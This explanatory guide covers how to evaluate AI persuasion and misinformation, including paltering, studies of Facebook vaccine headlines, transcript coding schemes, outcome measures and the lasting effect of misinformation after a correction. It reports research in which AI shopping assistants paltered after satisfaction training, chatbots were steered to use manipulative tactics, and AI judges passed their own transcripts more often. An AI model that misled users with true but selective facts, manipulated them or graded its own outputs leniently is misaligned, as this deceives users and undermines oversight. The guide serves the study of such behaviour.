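The misleading true statement worked almost as well as the lie. The $1.2 million price difference was not statistically significant, but with fewer than 30 sellers in each group, the lie's true advantage could have been as large as about $3.7 million. Sellers trusted the buyer about equally in all three groups until the researchers revealed the plan, so asking participants whether they trusted the speaker would not have exposed the deception.

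People also seem more comfortable paltering than lying. In an online experiment with 550 people, 71% chose to mislead a car buyer when they could do it with a true statement, compared with 55% when they had to lie, even though the lie was more likely to earn them a bonus.

One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled the paper's data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data only for a survey of executives, not for either of these experiments, and the fourth didn't know.

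Language models also produce misleading true statements, a practice called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied AI shopping assistants that knew more about the products than the shoppers did. Another AI model labeled the assistants' replies, and the researchers then estimated how much each kind of misleading talk reduced the value of the shopper's choice. After training that rewarded user satisfaction, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.89 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.53 for claims made without evidence. Before the training, the losses were similar (0.49 and 0.58). The assistants ran on small models that are now old, and the study didn't assign paltering at random, so these figures are a reason to look for paltering in newer models but don't show how much harm it does there.

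### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Online, a misleading true statement may reach far more people than a lie. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much vaccine-related links lowered Americans' intentions to get a Covid-19 vaccine in the first three months of 2021.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes research that began with two survey experiments on a total of 18,725 people. In one, 8,603 Americans answered questions about their willingness to take the vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. Seeing a single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, though some items lowered them much more than others. In the other, 10,122 people went through the same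 procedure with 90 vaccine articles widely shared on Facebook.

The researchers then asked a separate group of people to rate the headlines on several features, such as how plausible and surprising they were. They used these ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 popular vaccine links. They then combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many people had viewed the link.

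Links that fact-checkers had flagged did more harm per view than unflagged ones, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. The most-viewed link was an accurate Chicago Tribune story whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a Covid vaccine. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline while scrolling never open the article.

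*Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) reports that the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, averaged over US Facebook users. Unflagged content that encouraged scepticism about the vaccine lowered them by an estimated 2.3 points or so, about 46 times as much.

These figures are consistent with each other. An average fall of 0.05 points across 233 million users is about 1.3 points per view of a flagged link, close to the 1.5 points in the experiment. The unflagged stories did 46 times as much harm in total but less harm per view, so they must have had more than 46 times as many views, or over 400 million.

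### Exposure multiplied by effect

The calculation behind the Facebook estimate is simple:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{number of exposures} \times \text{average effect per exposure}$$

In an invented example, one post falsely claims that a banana a day causes radiation sickness, and another accurately reports that bananas set off alarms at a port. Both make readers more likely to believe that bananas are dangerous.

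| Invented post | Belief change per reader | Readers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 5 points | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Accurate but misleading | 1 point | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The false post is five times as persuasive, but the accurate one has ten times the total effect. (Whether it does ten times the harm is another matter. If people give up bananas only after a large shift in belief, moving a million people by 1 point each may change very few diets.)

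In the Facebook study, the flagged falsehoods were more persuasive per view, but the sceptical stories had a larger total effect because far more people saw them. The study therefore does not show that mild falsehoods are more persuasive per view than outrageous ones. It also does not conflict with the German experiment in which readers found partly false articles more credible than fabricated ones, because finding an article credible is different from changing one's intentions after reading it.

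A persuasion trial measures the effect per exposure, because the researchers decide what each participant sees. To estimate total harm, evaluators also need to know how many people would see the claim outside the trial. For a model's ordinary errors, they could estimate how many users ask the relevant question and how often the model gets it wrong. For deliberate misuse, they would need to estimate how many people an operator could reach before a platform stopped the campaign. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so evaluators should report the effect per exposure separately from any total.

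The share of views that went to flagged links is also a poor guide to other settings. Facebook pushed flagged links down in users' feeds, which probably explains some of the difference in views. No fact-checker can intervene like this in a private conversation with a chatbot, so an outright falsehood might reach a larger share of its potential audience there.

### How far to trust the 46-fold figure

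The comparison is between flagged and unflagged links, which is not quite the same as false and true ones. Fact-checkers can't review everything, so some unflagged links may have contained falsehoods. The data also left out videos, photos and text that users posted directly.

Allen and colleagues tested 130 headlines on people and predicted the effects of the rest. Participants in the first experiment saw a single item, but many Facebook users must have seen several. If the tenth alarming headline has less effect than the first, adding up the effects of single views will overstate the total effect.

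The outcome was also people's stated intention to get vaccinated, not whether they did. A fall of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, but the researchers estimated that only about 3 million more Americans would have got vaccinated without this content. Allen calls the 3 million figure a back-of-the-envelope estimate in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

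*Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments in which one true or false item about vaccination did not significantly change people's intentions. This doesn't contradict the 1.5-point effect, which is small enough for many experiments to miss. But a small error in the estimated effect per view becomes a large error when multiplied by hundreds of millions of views.

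Even so, the gap between the two kinds of content is too wide for moderate errors to reverse. If the true effect per view of the unflagged stories were only a quarter of the estimate, their total effect would still be more than ten times that of the flagged links. The study covers one vaccine in one country, though, so there is no reason to expect a ratio of 46 for other topics.

### What made headlines harmful

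The only rated feature that consistently predicted how much a headline lowered vaccination intentions was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. False headlines lowered intentions more on average, but whether a headline was false made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the implied health risk. Whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality outlet also made no significant difference.

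Plausibility did not consistently predict the effect either, despite the evidence that plausible claims shift beliefs more easily. This may be because people can change their intentions without much belief in a claim. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a vaccine is dangerous may put off the appointment while still rating the claim as probably false. When the outcome is a decision, evaluators should ask raters how serious the consequences would be if the claim were true, and match claims on that as well as on plausibility. Otherwise, they may conclude that plausibility doesn't matter because a frightening but implausible claim changed people's decisions.

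Sahil Loomba and colleagues (2021) tested vaccine misinformation on people in the UK and the US in September 2020, before either country had approved a Covid-19 vaccine. Dunning reports in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that 3,000 people in each country saw misinformation from social media, while another 1,000 saw accurate information. Among those shown misinformation, the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine fell by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US. These falls aren't directly comparable with the 1.5 points in the Facebook study, partly because each person in Loomba's study saw five posts. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, calls even this decline small.

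Scientific-sounding misinformation had the strongest association with lower intentions to get vaccinated. However, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative, the most damaging images both cited articles and linked the vaccine directly to adverse effects. The scientific tone may have persuaded people, or the health warning may have had most of the effect, as the Facebook results would suggest. An evaluator could test this by randomly assigning people to read the same harmless warning with or without a citation.

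### Testing both kinds of message

Evaluators can test both false statements and misleading true ones against the same false conclusion, as Rogers and colleagues did with the land buyer. In the banana example, one group would read that two bananas a day give you a harmful dose of radiation. A second group would read the accurate but misleading message, and a third would read that message with the actual dose added. A control group would read about something else. Everyone would then rate the claim that eating bananas exposes people to harmful radiation.

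Suppose that, relative to the control group, belief rises by 9 points after the false statement, 7 after the misleading message and 1 after the complete one. Leaving out the dose then accounts for 6 of the misleading message's 7 points, and lying adds only 2 more. A filter for false statements would therefore remove little of the effect.

In a test of deliberate misuse, the same comparison works with a live chatbot. The team can let the model use any argument with one group and only accurate statements with another, then check the transcripts to see whether it complied. To test for unprompted manipulation, the team can give a sales chatbot an unfavorable fact about its product and have the customer ask about it. If the chatbot responds with a different fact that is true but flattering, it has misled the customer, and the team knows it had the relevant information.

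### A coding scheme for transcripts

To find misleading true statements, coders have to judge the message as a whole as well as its parts. Before they start, the team should write a short reference for each topic with the relevant facts and their sources. Coders can then record three things about each transcript:

- **Accuracy of each claim.** Coders split the text into checkable claims and mark each one as accurate, inaccurate or impossible to verify.
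- **Omitted context.** They note which facts in the reference are missing and would change what a reader concludes.
- **Accuracy of the overall conclusion.** They write down in one sentence what an ordinary reader would take away, and compare it with the reference.

The banana message would get these codes:

| Part of the message | Code |
|---|---|
| Bananas are rich in potassium | Accurate |
| A tiny part of all potassium is radioactive | Accurate |
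| A lorryload can set off radiation alarms | Accurate |
| Some people eat two or three a day | Accurate |
| Omitted context | The dose from one banana is about a hundredth of a normal day's exposure |
| Overall conclusion: eating bananas exposes people to harmful radiation | Inaccurate |

Suppose a message says that a banana contains 900 milligrams of potassium, that a little of this potassium is radioactive, and that the dose is far too small to matter. The potassium figure is about twice the real one, but the conclusion is correct. Counting false statements gives this message one error and the misleading message none, even though the misleading message is more harmful. The team should therefore report the shares of inaccurate claims and inaccurate conclusions separately.

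Coders need a strict rule for omissions because every message leaves something out. *ASSERT*, a Microsoft paper on auditing AI systems (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), counts an omission only if it creates a false impression that matters to the user's understanding or decisions. Its example is an assistant that calls a plan approved when the approval depends on a safety review. Leaving out a number can be enough to create a false impression. Penn Engineering quotes Allen on a popular Facebook story from 2020. The story accurately reported that someone had found military ballots in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump, but the headline didn't mention that there were only nine.

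If coders can't agree on whether an omission matters, the team can show one group of raters the message alone and another group the message with the missing fact added. If the two groups' beliefs clearly differ, the omission matters.

Whether to count honest mistakes depends on what the team wants to measure. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a paper on deception in language models, does not count ordinary factual errors or open persuasion as deceptive. These exclusions make sense when measuring propensity (how often a model deceives), but when measuring efficacy (how much its responses change beliefs), coders should still record the inaccurate conclusion.

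Evaluators also need to decide how to treat misrepresentations that the model corrects later in the conversation. Fogliato and colleagues still count them, which suits a measure of how prone a model is to misrepresent things. When the transcript comes from a trial that measures belief at the end, coders should also record what a reader would conclude from the whole conversation.

Coders often disagree about whether a message is misleading. When Liang and colleagues had people label AI responses for paltering and similar tactics, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI judges also disagree. Fogliato and colleagues had three models score the same 120 transcripts for deception, and the models passed 80%, 82% and 95% of them. The two judges with similar pass rates flagged 36 transcripts between them, but only 10 of those were flagged by both.

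The choice of judge also changed which system seemed most honest. As the judge, GPT-5.5 passed its own transcripts most often, at 82%, compared with 64% for those of Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 passed 97% of its own transcripts and 80% of those from GPT-5.5. A team that uses AI judges should run at least two from different developers, check a sample against human coders, and rank models only if the ranking holds for every judge.

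## Choosing what to measure: belief, sharing or behaviour

Evaluators can code a transcript to see how a chatbot handled the facts, but they have to question or observe participants to learn how the conversation affected them. Different measures can produce very different results. For example, someone who hears that bananas are dangerously radioactive may think the chatbot is knowledgeable without believing the claim, while someone else may doubt the claim but switch to apples just in case.

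The table shows how a team might measure six outcomes in a trial of the banana claim.

| Outcome | Example question or task |
|---|---|
| Perceived credibility | How trustworthy was the chatbot's information? |
| Belief in the claim | How likely is it that eating bananas exposes people to harmful radiation? |
| Related attitude | Is it a good or a bad idea for schools to serve bananas? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of your answer about radiation? |
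| Willingness to share | How likely are you to tell a friend about this? |
| Costly action | Will you give up 20p of your bonus to swap a free banana for an apple? |

### Credibility and belief

A credibility rating is a judgement of the message or its source. It shows whether a message arouses suspicion, which is useful to know about an outright fabrication, but it doesn't measure belief change. A reader who already thought bananas were dangerous may rate a message saying so 7 out of 7 without changing their belief, while a sceptic may rate it 2 and still go from 5 to 15 on the belief scale.

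Credibility ratings are also a poor guide to whether a message was accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no correlation (r = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Credibility ratings are even less suited to detecting true but misleading statements, because every sentence may deserve its high rating.

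For most plainly false claims, the best main outcome is belief in the claim itself. For a misleading true statement, such as that a lorryload of bananas can set off radiation alarms, the team has to ask about the false conclusion instead, because participants who agree with the statement are right. The weakness of belief ratings is that participants have nothing at stake when they give them, and a rise from 5 to 15 may not change what a person does.

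### Attitudes and confidence

An apple company that spreads rumours about radiation in bananas wants people to think worse of bananas, whether or not they believe the rumours. Attitude questions measure this wider effect, so they suit misleading true statements and other claims whose real purpose is to change an opinion. But attitudes have many causes, and questions about them often have no correct answer, so it is hard to say whether a shift is harmful.

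*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes the effects of misinformation as typically very large on beliefs, considerably smaller on attitudes, and small on intentions. Two teams testing the same chatbot on the same claim could therefore disagree about how dangerous the chatbot is only because one asked about beliefs and the other about attitudes.

Someone who rates their belief in a claim at 50 may have no idea whether it is true, or may have looked into it and decided it could go either way. A separate confidence question distinguishes the two. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment that measured both belief and confidence before and after a conversation of 7 to 10 turns. Measuring confidence is most useful for implausible claims and for campaigns that aim to confuse people, because a chatbot might leave someone's belief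 at 10 but make them much less sure of it. Confidence alone can mislead, because a person who goes from being certain that bananas are safe to being certain that they are dangerous shows no change in confidence.

### Sharing and costly action

Willingness to share helps predict how many people a claim will reach. It is a poor substitute for belief, because people sometimes share things they know are false, for instance when they find them entertaining or expect social rewards. Others protect their reputation by keeping quiet about things they believe. In the conspiracy experiments, chatbots that promoted a theory raised belief in it far more than willingness to post about it. Willingness to share is most informative for outrageous falsehoods, which may spread widely even if hardly anyone believes them. The team should also ask what people would write when sharing a claim, since some would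 be mocking it.

An action that requires participants to give up money, time or privacy is the best evidence that an influence matters outside the survey. This measure suits believable claims that give people a reason to act, unlike a false claim about the height of the Eiffel Tower. Actions also depend on things besides the claim, so a change in belief may produce no visible change in behaviour. For example, whether someone pays 20p to avoid a banana also depends on how much they like bananas and how much they need the 20p.

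### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and actions. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country.

Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance, they split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but with more drawbacks. About a third of participants then turned over the one-sided information cards described earlier. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one side. The model was instructed either to use manipulative tactics (explicit steering) or not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone (non-explicit steering).

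Everyone then gave their position again and had two chances to act on it. The easier one was to sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. The other involved money. US participants, for example, could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on their investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of their chosen supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.

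The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who didn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. Each cell gives explicit steering first and non-explicit steering second, and bold marks a significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | **1.46**, **1.39** | **4.76**, **3.53** | 1.04, **0.73** |
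| Flipped belief | **2.10**, **1.83** | **3.44**, **3.05** | **1.42**, 0.79 |
| Petition or advice | **1.34**, **1.25** | 1.20, 1.16 | 1.07, 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25, 1.25 | **1.52**, **1.38** | 1.16, 1.02 |

Finance had the largest odds ratio, 4.76, in large part because its cards were weak. Among people whose belief could be strengthened, the finance cards strengthened it for only 17%, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the health cards. With explicit steering, the model strengthened belief for 49% in finance, its lowest share, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group.

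The figures for flipped beliefs are better evidence that the model did well in finance. The explicitly steered model flipped the beliefs of 65% of people in finance and 49% in policy, while the cards flipped similar shares in both (35% in finance and 31% in policy). Yet participants rated the model as slightly more knowledgeable about policy, which is another reason not to treat credibility as a measure of persuasion.

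Effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. In finance, 62% of people staked money after explicit steering and 60% after non-explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards. The model had no clear effect on donations in the policy studies, or on either action in the health studies.

#### Tactics and success

Another AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the persuading model's responses with explicit steering and 8.8% with non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions changed beliefs about equally often. Explicit steering strengthened belief in 56% of people and flipped it in 49%, compared with 55% and 46% for non-explicit steering, and neither difference was significant.

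People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to fear when a participant isn't being persuaded, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The counts are also rough, because the AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Such errors tend to hide a real link between tactics and success, so the finding that frequency didn't consistently predict success is weaker than it would be with perfect counts.

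#### Differences between countries

Every outcome differed between countries in every domain. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, people in India were more likely to take both kinds of action, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Measuring only beliefs would therefore have ranked the countries differently from measuring only actions.

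These comparisons pool the conditions instead of comparing the model with the cards within each country, so they don't show that the model was more effective in one country than in another. People in India may have been readier to sign and donate whatever they had read. The policies, the funds and the value of the bonuses also differed between the countries.

### What "strengthened" and "flipped" leave out

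Akbulut and colleagues had ratings from 0 to 100 but turned them into yes-or-no outcomes. A belief counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the model's side. It counted as strengthened if the person began on the model's side (or at exactly 50) and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Suppose the model argues for a proposal, and four people respond like this:

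| Before | After | Movement | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 51 | 2 points | Flipped |
| 5 | 49 | 44 points | Not flipped |
| 90 | 95 | 5 points | Strengthened |
| 60 | 79 | 19 points | Not strengthened |

The measure counts the two people who moved furthest as failures. It also counts people who moved away from the model's side the same as people who didn't move, so it can't show whether the model turned anyone against its position.

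Counting only the people whose belief crosses the midpoint would be a serious problem in a test of implausible falsehoods. If a chatbot raised everyone's belief in an absurd claim from 5 to 40 on a 100-point scale, the evaluation would record no effect because nobody crossed the midpoint. Crossing it can still matter, for example when people must vote yes or no, so a team can report the share who crossed alongside the average change in points.

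### Which side did people act for?

In the policy studies, the petition that participants could sign and the campaign group they could donate to always matched their own final position. So someone who argued with the model, became more opposed to its proposal and signed a petition against that proposal would have counted as taking action.

In a hypothetical study, 100 people read cards and another 100 talk with a model that favours a proposal. Both groups end up with 50 people in favour and 50 against. After the cards, 20 people on each side sign a petition for their side, compared with 30 on each side after the conversation. The model has raised the signing rate from 40% to 60% by making people on both sides keener to act, without winning anyone over.

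The real increase, from 34% after the cards to 40% with explicit steering, could partly have arisen this way. The paper's list of measures describes the petition as aligned with the model's goal, but this conflicts with the paper's account of the procedure. The published counts also don't separate signatures for the model's side from signatures against it. The money measures in finance and health have the same weakness, because people staked their bonus on their own final plan or supplement. A simple fix is to offer everyone the same petition, or to offer both and count only signatures for the model's side.

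### What the nine studies show about falsehoods

The studies show that a model can sway people more than reading one-sided material does, at least on policy and finance, even when it is told not to deceive them. They don't show how readily people accept falsehoods, because whether the police should use facial recognition is a matter of opinion, and there is no true answer about which of two imaginary supplements works better.

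Explicit steering gave the model more room to mislead, since the eight tactics included making false promises and exaggerating dangers. But the tactics don't cover false statements in general, so the 30.3% doesn't measure how often the model lied. A model could get every fact wrong and still score zero if it used none of the tactics. A team that wants to study falsehoods could keep this design, replace the topics with plainly false claims, and fact-check the transcripts.

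### Petitions and donations with a fixed side

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, avoided the problem of matched petitions by choosing the side in advance. They assigned 14,779 UK adults to real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. A chatbot tried to get people to sign, while a control group discussed something neutral. People had to enter their name and email address for their signature to count. The chatbot raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

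The chatbots and instructions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both correlations are very uncertain because they rest on so few points. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible.

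Of the eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a strategy that could combine all the others). Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An evaluation that measures only belief could therefore miss an important kind of harm, in which a chatbot persuades someone who already believes a falsehood to act on it.

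The June 2026 study of expert persuaders also measured real donations. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The model had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

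The charity was the same for everyone, so these donations show movement towards the persuader's goal. They also had real consequences, unlike those in the Google DeepMind studies. But £1 is a small sum, particularly when people have only just received it, and Save the Children is a real charity with a good case for support. The result shows that AI can persuade people to give a little money, but it doesn't show that AI could do so with a false story.

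### Does believing a falsehood change what people do?

The clearest evidence that a false belief can change behaviour comes from experiments on food. *Debriefing works* describes how researchers have tried to convince people that a particular food once made them sick. Many came to believe this or even to remember it, and were then unwilling to eat the food when offered it. The false belief is mundane and believable, and it leads directly to a small decision.

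Vaccination is a much bigger decision, and false headlines seem to affect it less. In their third experiment, de Saint Laurent and colleagues found that showing people a false anti-vaccine headline several times made it seem more accurate but had no substantial effect on their intentions to get vaccinated. They also describe an earlier experiment by Greene and Murphy with 3,746 people. A false story that a contact-tracing app was monitoring people's activities lowered intentions to download it by 5%, but one about a vaccine conspiracy had no significant effect.

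Intentions are only a stand-in for behaviour, and few studies observe behaviour itself. In Italy, one study used language differences in South Tyrol to estimate how much false news people had seen, and found no significant effect on voting for populist parties. But another Italian study found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood vaccination rates. Correlations between belief and behaviour are harder to interpret, because people also adjust their beliefs to fit what they already do. In one analysis, people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted their later belief in Covid-19 conspiracy theories.

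Evaluators can't assume that a rise in belief will lead to action, or that a lack of action means nobody believed the claim. For most false claims, belief should be the main outcome, with one small, safe action as a secondary one. The team should name both before it collects data, because a team that tests six independent outcomes at the usual 5% level has about a 26% chance of finding at least one statistically significant effect even if the chatbot has no effect.

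### Participants who guess the aim

A participant who rates a claim, hears a chatbot argue for it and then sees the same question again may well guess what the study is about. Some people will then give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. A control group doesn't necessarily remove this effect, because people who chatted about an unrelated topic, such as travel, have much less reason to guess that the researchers hope to see their opinion of the claim change.

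Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether online participants change their answers to match what researchers expect. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers didn't consistently do so. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) offers a less reassuring explanation, that people in online surveys may not pay enough attention to respond to such information. Someone who has just talked with a chatbot for ten minutes has probably paid more attention than someone clicking through a survey, so the finding may not fully apply to persuasion trials.

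De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks. Their estimated bounds on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 4 points on a belief scale with a standard deviation of 30 points. A bias of this size would matter little for a 14-point shift in belief caused by a chatbot, but it could account for all of a 2-point effect on an absurd claim.

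Other evidence also suggests that large effects of AI on attitudes are mostly genuine. In the expert persuader study, the effect on attitudes was much smaller after five to ten months but still detectable. The researchers argue that such a lasting effect would be unlikely if participants had merely been trying to please them.

Guessing what the chatbot is up to, as opposed to what the researchers expect, may have the opposite effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In a trial where many participants see through the chatbot, the measured effect could therefore be too low. (A warning made no clear difference in the earlier experiment on debunking conspiracy theories.)

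Researchers can make the aim of a study harder for participants to guess. De Saint Laurent and colleagues told participants they were studying reactions to news stories, and used opinions about vaccines that participants had already given the recruitment platform. They also mixed the question about vaccination with others about exercise, screen time and air travel. The earlier trial of vaccine misinformation in the UK and the US asked people after each post whether it had made them less inclined to get vaccinated, which de Saint Laurent and colleagues suspect may have contributed to the effect it found. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with such effects.

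The team should also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, as *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) did. But it shouldn't drop everyone who guessed correctly. People who heard a chatbot push a claim are more likely to guess correctly than people who talked about travel, so dropping them would make the two groups no longer comparable. If the team is seriously worried that participants are trying to please the researchers, it can tell a random half of each group what it expects to find. If belief rises by 12 points among those who were told and 11 among those who weren't, and the trial is large enough to have detected a difference that matters, wanting to please the researchers probably explains little of the result.

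## Testing what remains after a correction and a delay

Evaluators who persuade volunteers of something false should correct it before the volunteers leave. They can then ask for one more belief rating. Even if belief is back where it started, the falsehood may still have an effect, because people sometimes keep reasoning from a claim after they accept that it is false. The correction may also wear off by the following week.

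### The warehouse fire

Much of the research uses the same short story. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the continued influence effect*, gave American psychology students a booklet of messages about a warehouse fire and asked them to read it as they would a newspaper. Early on, the students learned that a short circuit in a closet might have started the fire. One group then read that someone had carelessly stored cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the closet, and later read a correction saying the closet had been empty. The control group learned that the closet was empty without reading about paint or gas.

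Everyone then answered open questions such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read about the paint and gas referred to them much more often, a difference of 1.52 standard deviations that is known as the continued influence effect.

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, participants divided 10 points among four possible answers, one of which involved the paint and gas. Those who had read the falsehood and its retraction gave the paint-and-gas answers an average of 21.7 of the 60 points, and the control group gave them 15.8. An even split would have given them 15, so the control group showed almost no preference for them. The effect was 0.69 standard deviations,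 less than half the size of the original effect. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

### Why people go on using a retracted cause

One possible reason is that a correction leaves people without an explanation, and they may prefer a discredited one to none. For example, gas cylinders in a closet would explain why a fire in a paper warehouse caused explosions. If people then learn that the closet was empty, they no longer have an explanation for the explosions.

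Two results support this. In a separate conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people relied on discredited information when it explained what caused the events in the story, but not when the text mentioned the same things in passing. People also rely less on a falsehood when the correction offers another cause. In one experiment in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018), a retraction that also gave arson as the cause clearly reduced people's reliance on the paint and gas explanation, while a plain retraction had no significant effect.

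Another explanation is that people store both the falsehood and the correction but recall only the falsehood. This can't fully explain the effect, since *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) notes that it occurs even when people remember the retraction well.

In the familiarity version of the recall explanation, a claim that people have met several times comes to mind easily, but remembering that somebody refuted it takes effort. If so, corrections should weaken as memory for detail fades, and they do. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which reminding people of the original claim made the correction more effective, even though repeating a claim should make it more familiar. This may be because the reminder let readers see exactly what had changed.

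Connor Desai and Reimers also tested people who never read the original claim about paint and gas, only the correction, which mentioned a closet "reportedly containing" them. These participants still referred to paint and gas about as often as people who had read both messages. This casts some doubt on the gap explanation, because they had no earlier explanation to give up. They may have remembered the paint and gas and forgotten the context. But a gap could have the same effect, because someone who has no cause for the fire may seize on the only one the story mentions, even in a denial. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and both could be.

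### How much influence remains on average

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Misinformation still had a small average effect after it was corrected (r = −0.05, p = 0.045). That correlation is equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations, or 3 points on a belief scale with a standard deviation of 30.

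Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had met it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. A persuasive chatbot that repeats its claim over a ten-minute conversation meets the repetition condition and perhaps one of the others.

Other meta-analyses measure how much a correction lowers belief in a falsehood compared with no correction, rather than how much of the falsehood's influence remains. A 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found a reduction of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. A later one on scientific topics, by two of the same researchers, found 0.39.

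The later paper's headline figure was neither of these quantities, and this started a dispute. The researchers combined the reduction due to corrections with the influence that remained, counting the remaining influence as negative, and got an average of 0.19, not significantly different from zero. Butler and colleagues objected that this mixed two different effects and had led other researchers to report that corrections don't work. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answer that they never said corrections don't work. They combined the effects partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both.

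Evaluators should report how much a correction reduces belief and how much of the falsehood's effect remains as separate figures, because their combined score is easy to misread. If a falsehood raises belief by 14 points and a correction removes 7 of them, the reduction and the remainder are both 7, and the combined score is zero even though the correction removed half the increase.

How well a correction works also depends on the type of claim. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a much stronger effect on misinformation researchers had made up (r = 0.48) than on real-world misinformation (r = 0.14). A team that tests its debriefing on an invented story about a warehouse may therefore overestimate how well it will work on the knuckle-cracking myth, which people have heard since childhood.

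### Asking directly and indirectly

A participant can accept that the closet was empty and still blame the gas cylinders for the explosion. Similarly, someone might read a correction about knuckle-cracking and rate the claim at 10 out of 100. Asked later why a pianist who always cracked her knuckles has stiff fingers at sixty, they might still mention the knuckles. Only the second answer shows that the claim still affects their reasoning. The German readers who accepted a fact-check about runners but still planned to keep their distance may be another example.

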